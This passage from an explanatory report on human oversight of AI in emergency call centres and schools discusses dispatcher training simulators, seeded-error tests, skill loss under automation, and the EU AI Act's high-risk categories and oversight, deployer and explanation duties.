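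The third lesson is to investigate trainees' complaints before changing the software. One trainee reported an error because the system had not credited her with verifying an address. The recording showed that she had asked for the address but not confirmed the spelling or cross-streets. In 28% of error reports, the evidence showed that the trainee, not the system, had made the mistake. Chen and Ma attribute these reports to stress, though some trainees may simply have misunderstood the protocol. Most reports were not of this kind, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a complaint is an excuse.

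Chen and Ma recommend difficult calls followed by feedback that also mentions what the trainee did well. After they changed the feedback in this way, the share of users who completed the hardest sessions rose from 76% to 89%. They had no comparison group, so other changes during the six months could have contributed.

The system trains people to take calls, not to oversee AI. Trainees sometimes dispute the AI's assessment after a call, but the paper reports no test in which they have to reject wrong AI advice during a call. Chen and Ma also did not measure whether the practice improved performance on live calls.

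Nashville's simulator could provide such a test. In one simulated call, the software would wrongly flag "cardiac arrest" when a caller mentions his dizzy father's medical history. In another, the alert would be right although the caller insists the patient is breathing. In a third, the patient would be in cardiac arrest but the software would give no alert. The trainer would record whether the trainee asked about consciousness and breathing, and how she used the answers.

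This would be a form of seeded-error test, and a realistic one takes time. At Copenhagen's rate of correct alerts, a trainee would need about 112 alerts to see 20 correct ones. Those would take almost nine hours of calls at Nashville's average session length. Even if she handled all 20 correctly, her true rate of missing correct alerts could be as high as 14%. The centre could save time by making half the alerts correct, but trainees would then learn to expect far more real arrests than they will see at work.

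### Losing the skills needed for oversight

An overseer who can catch errors on her first day may be worse at it two years later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this risk to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice, so she is less prepared to step in when the system fails.

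Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. Users may have to approve so many steps that they stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper reviews research that links long-term use of automation to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity does not measure how many AI errors someone catches.

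Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and report no new experiment with dispatchers or teachers. The Turkish school experiment gives more direct evidence of harm, because students who had practised with a plain chatbot got 17% lower grades on a later exam without AI. But those students were still learning the material, so the result shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill and doesn't show that it makes experienced workers lose one.

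New staff may also miss chances to learn. In Craighead County, the AI agent handled around 2,500 routine calls without a dispatcher. New dispatchers could have used those calls to learn the county's rules, including the one that let Terra Summers catch the agent's mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep their professional skills. To check whether staff are keeping their skills, an organisation could test them without AI before it introduces a system, then every six months with new cases of similar difficulty. A teacher could mark ten essays without AI suggestions, and a dispatcher could take simulated calls with the alerts switched off. If scores fall, more unaided work seems a sensible first remedy. The organisation should also train staff who joined after it introduced the system, because it has no earlier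 score to compare theirs with.

### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties. It bans some practices, but its duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined by their purpose rather than by how often they make mistakes.

AI systems that handle emergency calls are high-risk if they evaluate or classify calls, dispatch responders or set priorities for dispatch, because these decisions affect people's lives, health and property in critical situations. AI systems used in education are high-risk when they could determine the course of someone's education or career, for example by deciding admissions or influencing final grades. Badly designed systems could also discriminate against some students.

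The table gives examples from two official guides, the European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Listening to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helping the call-taker classify it | Yes |
| Identifying urgent calls in a queue | Yes |
| Transcribing a call and picking out keywords without evaluating the call | No |
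| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| Writing progress reports that a teacher later uses to decide grades | Yes |
| Monitoring students for cheating during a test | Yes |
| Correcting mistakes in a language app that students choose to use and that leads to no qualification | No |
| Looking for inconsistencies in grades that teachers have already given | Usually exempt |

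Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert closely matches the first example, even though the dispatcher makes the final decision. A transcription tool that highlights "cardiac arrest" may fall outside the high-risk duties, but the duties apply if it uses those words to suggest how severe the call is. The dispatcher could see almost the same screen in either case.

When a teacher uses AI to help mark thirty essays, the risk category depends on how the output is used. Suggested marks for an end-of-year assessment are high-risk, but comments on a practice essay probably aren't, as long as nobody uses them to decide a grade. A student's use of a general chatbot at home to ask about photosynthesis also appears to fall outside the education category, although she is less able than her teacher to catch a mistake.

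Cameras like those at Kenwood High School may fall outside it too. The Commission's guide excludes systems that monitor corridors and canteens for bullying and alert staff, unless they identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The guide doesn't mention gun detection, so a European school would need legal advice on that.

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Organisations should check the date before relying on it, since the EU has already changed it once.

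### Duties of suppliers and organisations

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
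- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require any particular kind of explanation, such as a rationale. A supplier could help overseers interpret an alert by highlighting the words that triggered it or reporting how often past alerts were right. For a call centre, a safe state has to include a way for calls to reach a person, because it would be dangerous to switch off an AI call-answering service and leave callers in silence.

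The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and inform people when a system of this kind makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

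Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of outputs per overseer, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't entitle a teacher to a set number of minutes per essay. It also doesn't specifically protect an overseer who makes a wrong override in good faith, so an organisation should include that protection in its own policy.

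Organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. A dispatch centre may need to keep them for longer, if data protection law allows it, to collect enough rare errors to learn from. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers missed 54 cardiac arrests that the software had detected. The trial ran for about 16 months, so this is around 20 missed arrests in six months.

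Another duty extends to AI systems that aren't high-risk. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures that support its development, partly because the old rule burdened smaller organisations. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

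A school could therefore probably meet Article 4 by offering a good course, even if some teachers learned little from it. Article 26 will require more for a high-risk grading system, because the people assigned to oversee it must actually have the necessary competence.

### When someone can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the overseer, a right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in all but one of the listed areas. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

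That person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a student fails a final assessment after her teacher approved an AI's suggested mark. The school might explain that the AI suggested 46 out of 100 and that the teacher agreed because two of the four required sections were missing.

Copying the AI's rationale into a letter would be a poor way to explain a mark, because the rationale may not reflect what produced the mark and leaves out what the teacher did. If she approved the mark without reading the essay, she has to admit in any honest explanation that the AI effectively decided it. Teachers should therefore record a short reason when they approve an important grade, as well as when they change one.

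The right may have limited practical effect. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that it is overshadowed by a similar right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and covers only high-risk systems. The right also helps only people who know enough to ask. A caller who waited too long for an ambulance may never suspect that software ranked the call below someone else's, so the duty to inform people about AI is especially important.

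### American and British guidance

The AI Act doesn't govern how an American centre answers local 911 calls. The professional bodies APCO International and the National Emergency Number Association publish standards for training and quality assurance. Chen and Ma cite the 2015 editions, which came out well before language models could summarise a call. They also report that manual quality assurance covers fewer than 10% of calls. A centre that reviews calls at random at this rate would miss more than 90% of wrongly dismissed alerts, so it needs a separate review to catch them.

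Newer advice often comes from individuals and vendors. Christopher Ramos, police chief of Beaumont, California, recommends introducing AI in phases. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, he suggests that dispatchers could eventually supervise AI systems and step in when a call is complex or high-risk. This is one chief's opinion, not a national standard. If dispatchers take only the difficult calls, they will get less practice with routine ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

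In Britain, the Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI products in schools cover areas such as filtering, monitoring and testing. They mainly concern what suppliers should build. A product with excellent filters can still draft a wrong comment about a missing counterargument on a student's essay, so a school also needs to test how well its teachers catch such mistakes.

### Legal duties and what people managed in experiments

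Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but the experiments suggest that people often miss errors even when they are free to reject them.

| What overseers must be able to do | What happened in experiments and trials |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice problems | Trained tutors who saw a rationale corrected only a quarter of the AI's wrong labels |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Pupils who read that an AI tutor could make mistakes asked for more hints, but none of the hints was wrong |
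| Interpret the output correctly | Swedish dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence advice at almost the same rate |
| Override the output | Overrides at the Swedish centres lowered accuracy by about four percentage points |
| Stop the system | Clinicians watching Google's medical chatbot could stop a conversation, but never needed to for safety |

The legal duties may still be useful despite these results. Most participants had little or no training on the system, while the Act requires organisations to train their overseers. Oversight is also meant to deal with risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

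But nobody has shown that the required training would close the gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list overseers' duties but barely address whether people can realistically carry them out at each decision.

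Until regulators define effective oversight, an organisation can set its own standard. For example, a school might require teachers to catch at least 80% of deliberately planted errors in final grades while wrongly changing no more than 5% of correct marks. If trained teachers repeatedly miss these targets, the school should redesign the interface, reduce the workload or stop using the tool, rather than repeat the same training.

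### Oversight for accountability and appeal

Oversight can be worth having even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because someone has to answer for a decision, listen to objections and put mistakes right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge wrong or discriminatory decisions if they don't know how an organisation reached them. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

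An AI grader might deduct marks from a proof because it doesn't recognise the student's valid method. The teacher may approve the mark by mistake, but can correct it if the student explains the method. Having a teacher check the marks could therefore give this student a fair hearing even if it doesn't improve average accuracy.

This defence works better for grades than for emergency calls, because a school can correct a grade later but an appeal comes too late to make an ambulance arrive sooner. Appeals also miss many errors, because students rarely complain about marks that are too high, and the Munich students could not always tell that their feedback was wrong. An organisation that relies on appeals still needs to audit decisions that nobody has challenged.

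Naming a responsible person can also be unfair to them. If a centre gives a dispatcher 20 seconds to judge alerts that are usually false, much of the responsibility for a missed cardiac arrest belongs to the people who set the alert threshold, staffing and training. The dispatcher should answer for what she could have known and done in that time, such as asking the required questions and recording the reason for her decision. Reviewers should apply the same test to alerts she accepted, so that following the software isn't automatically the safer choice for her.

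Whoever hears an appeal needs the authority to change the result and more time than the first overseer had. In a school, this could be another teacher, who should mark the essay before seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's.
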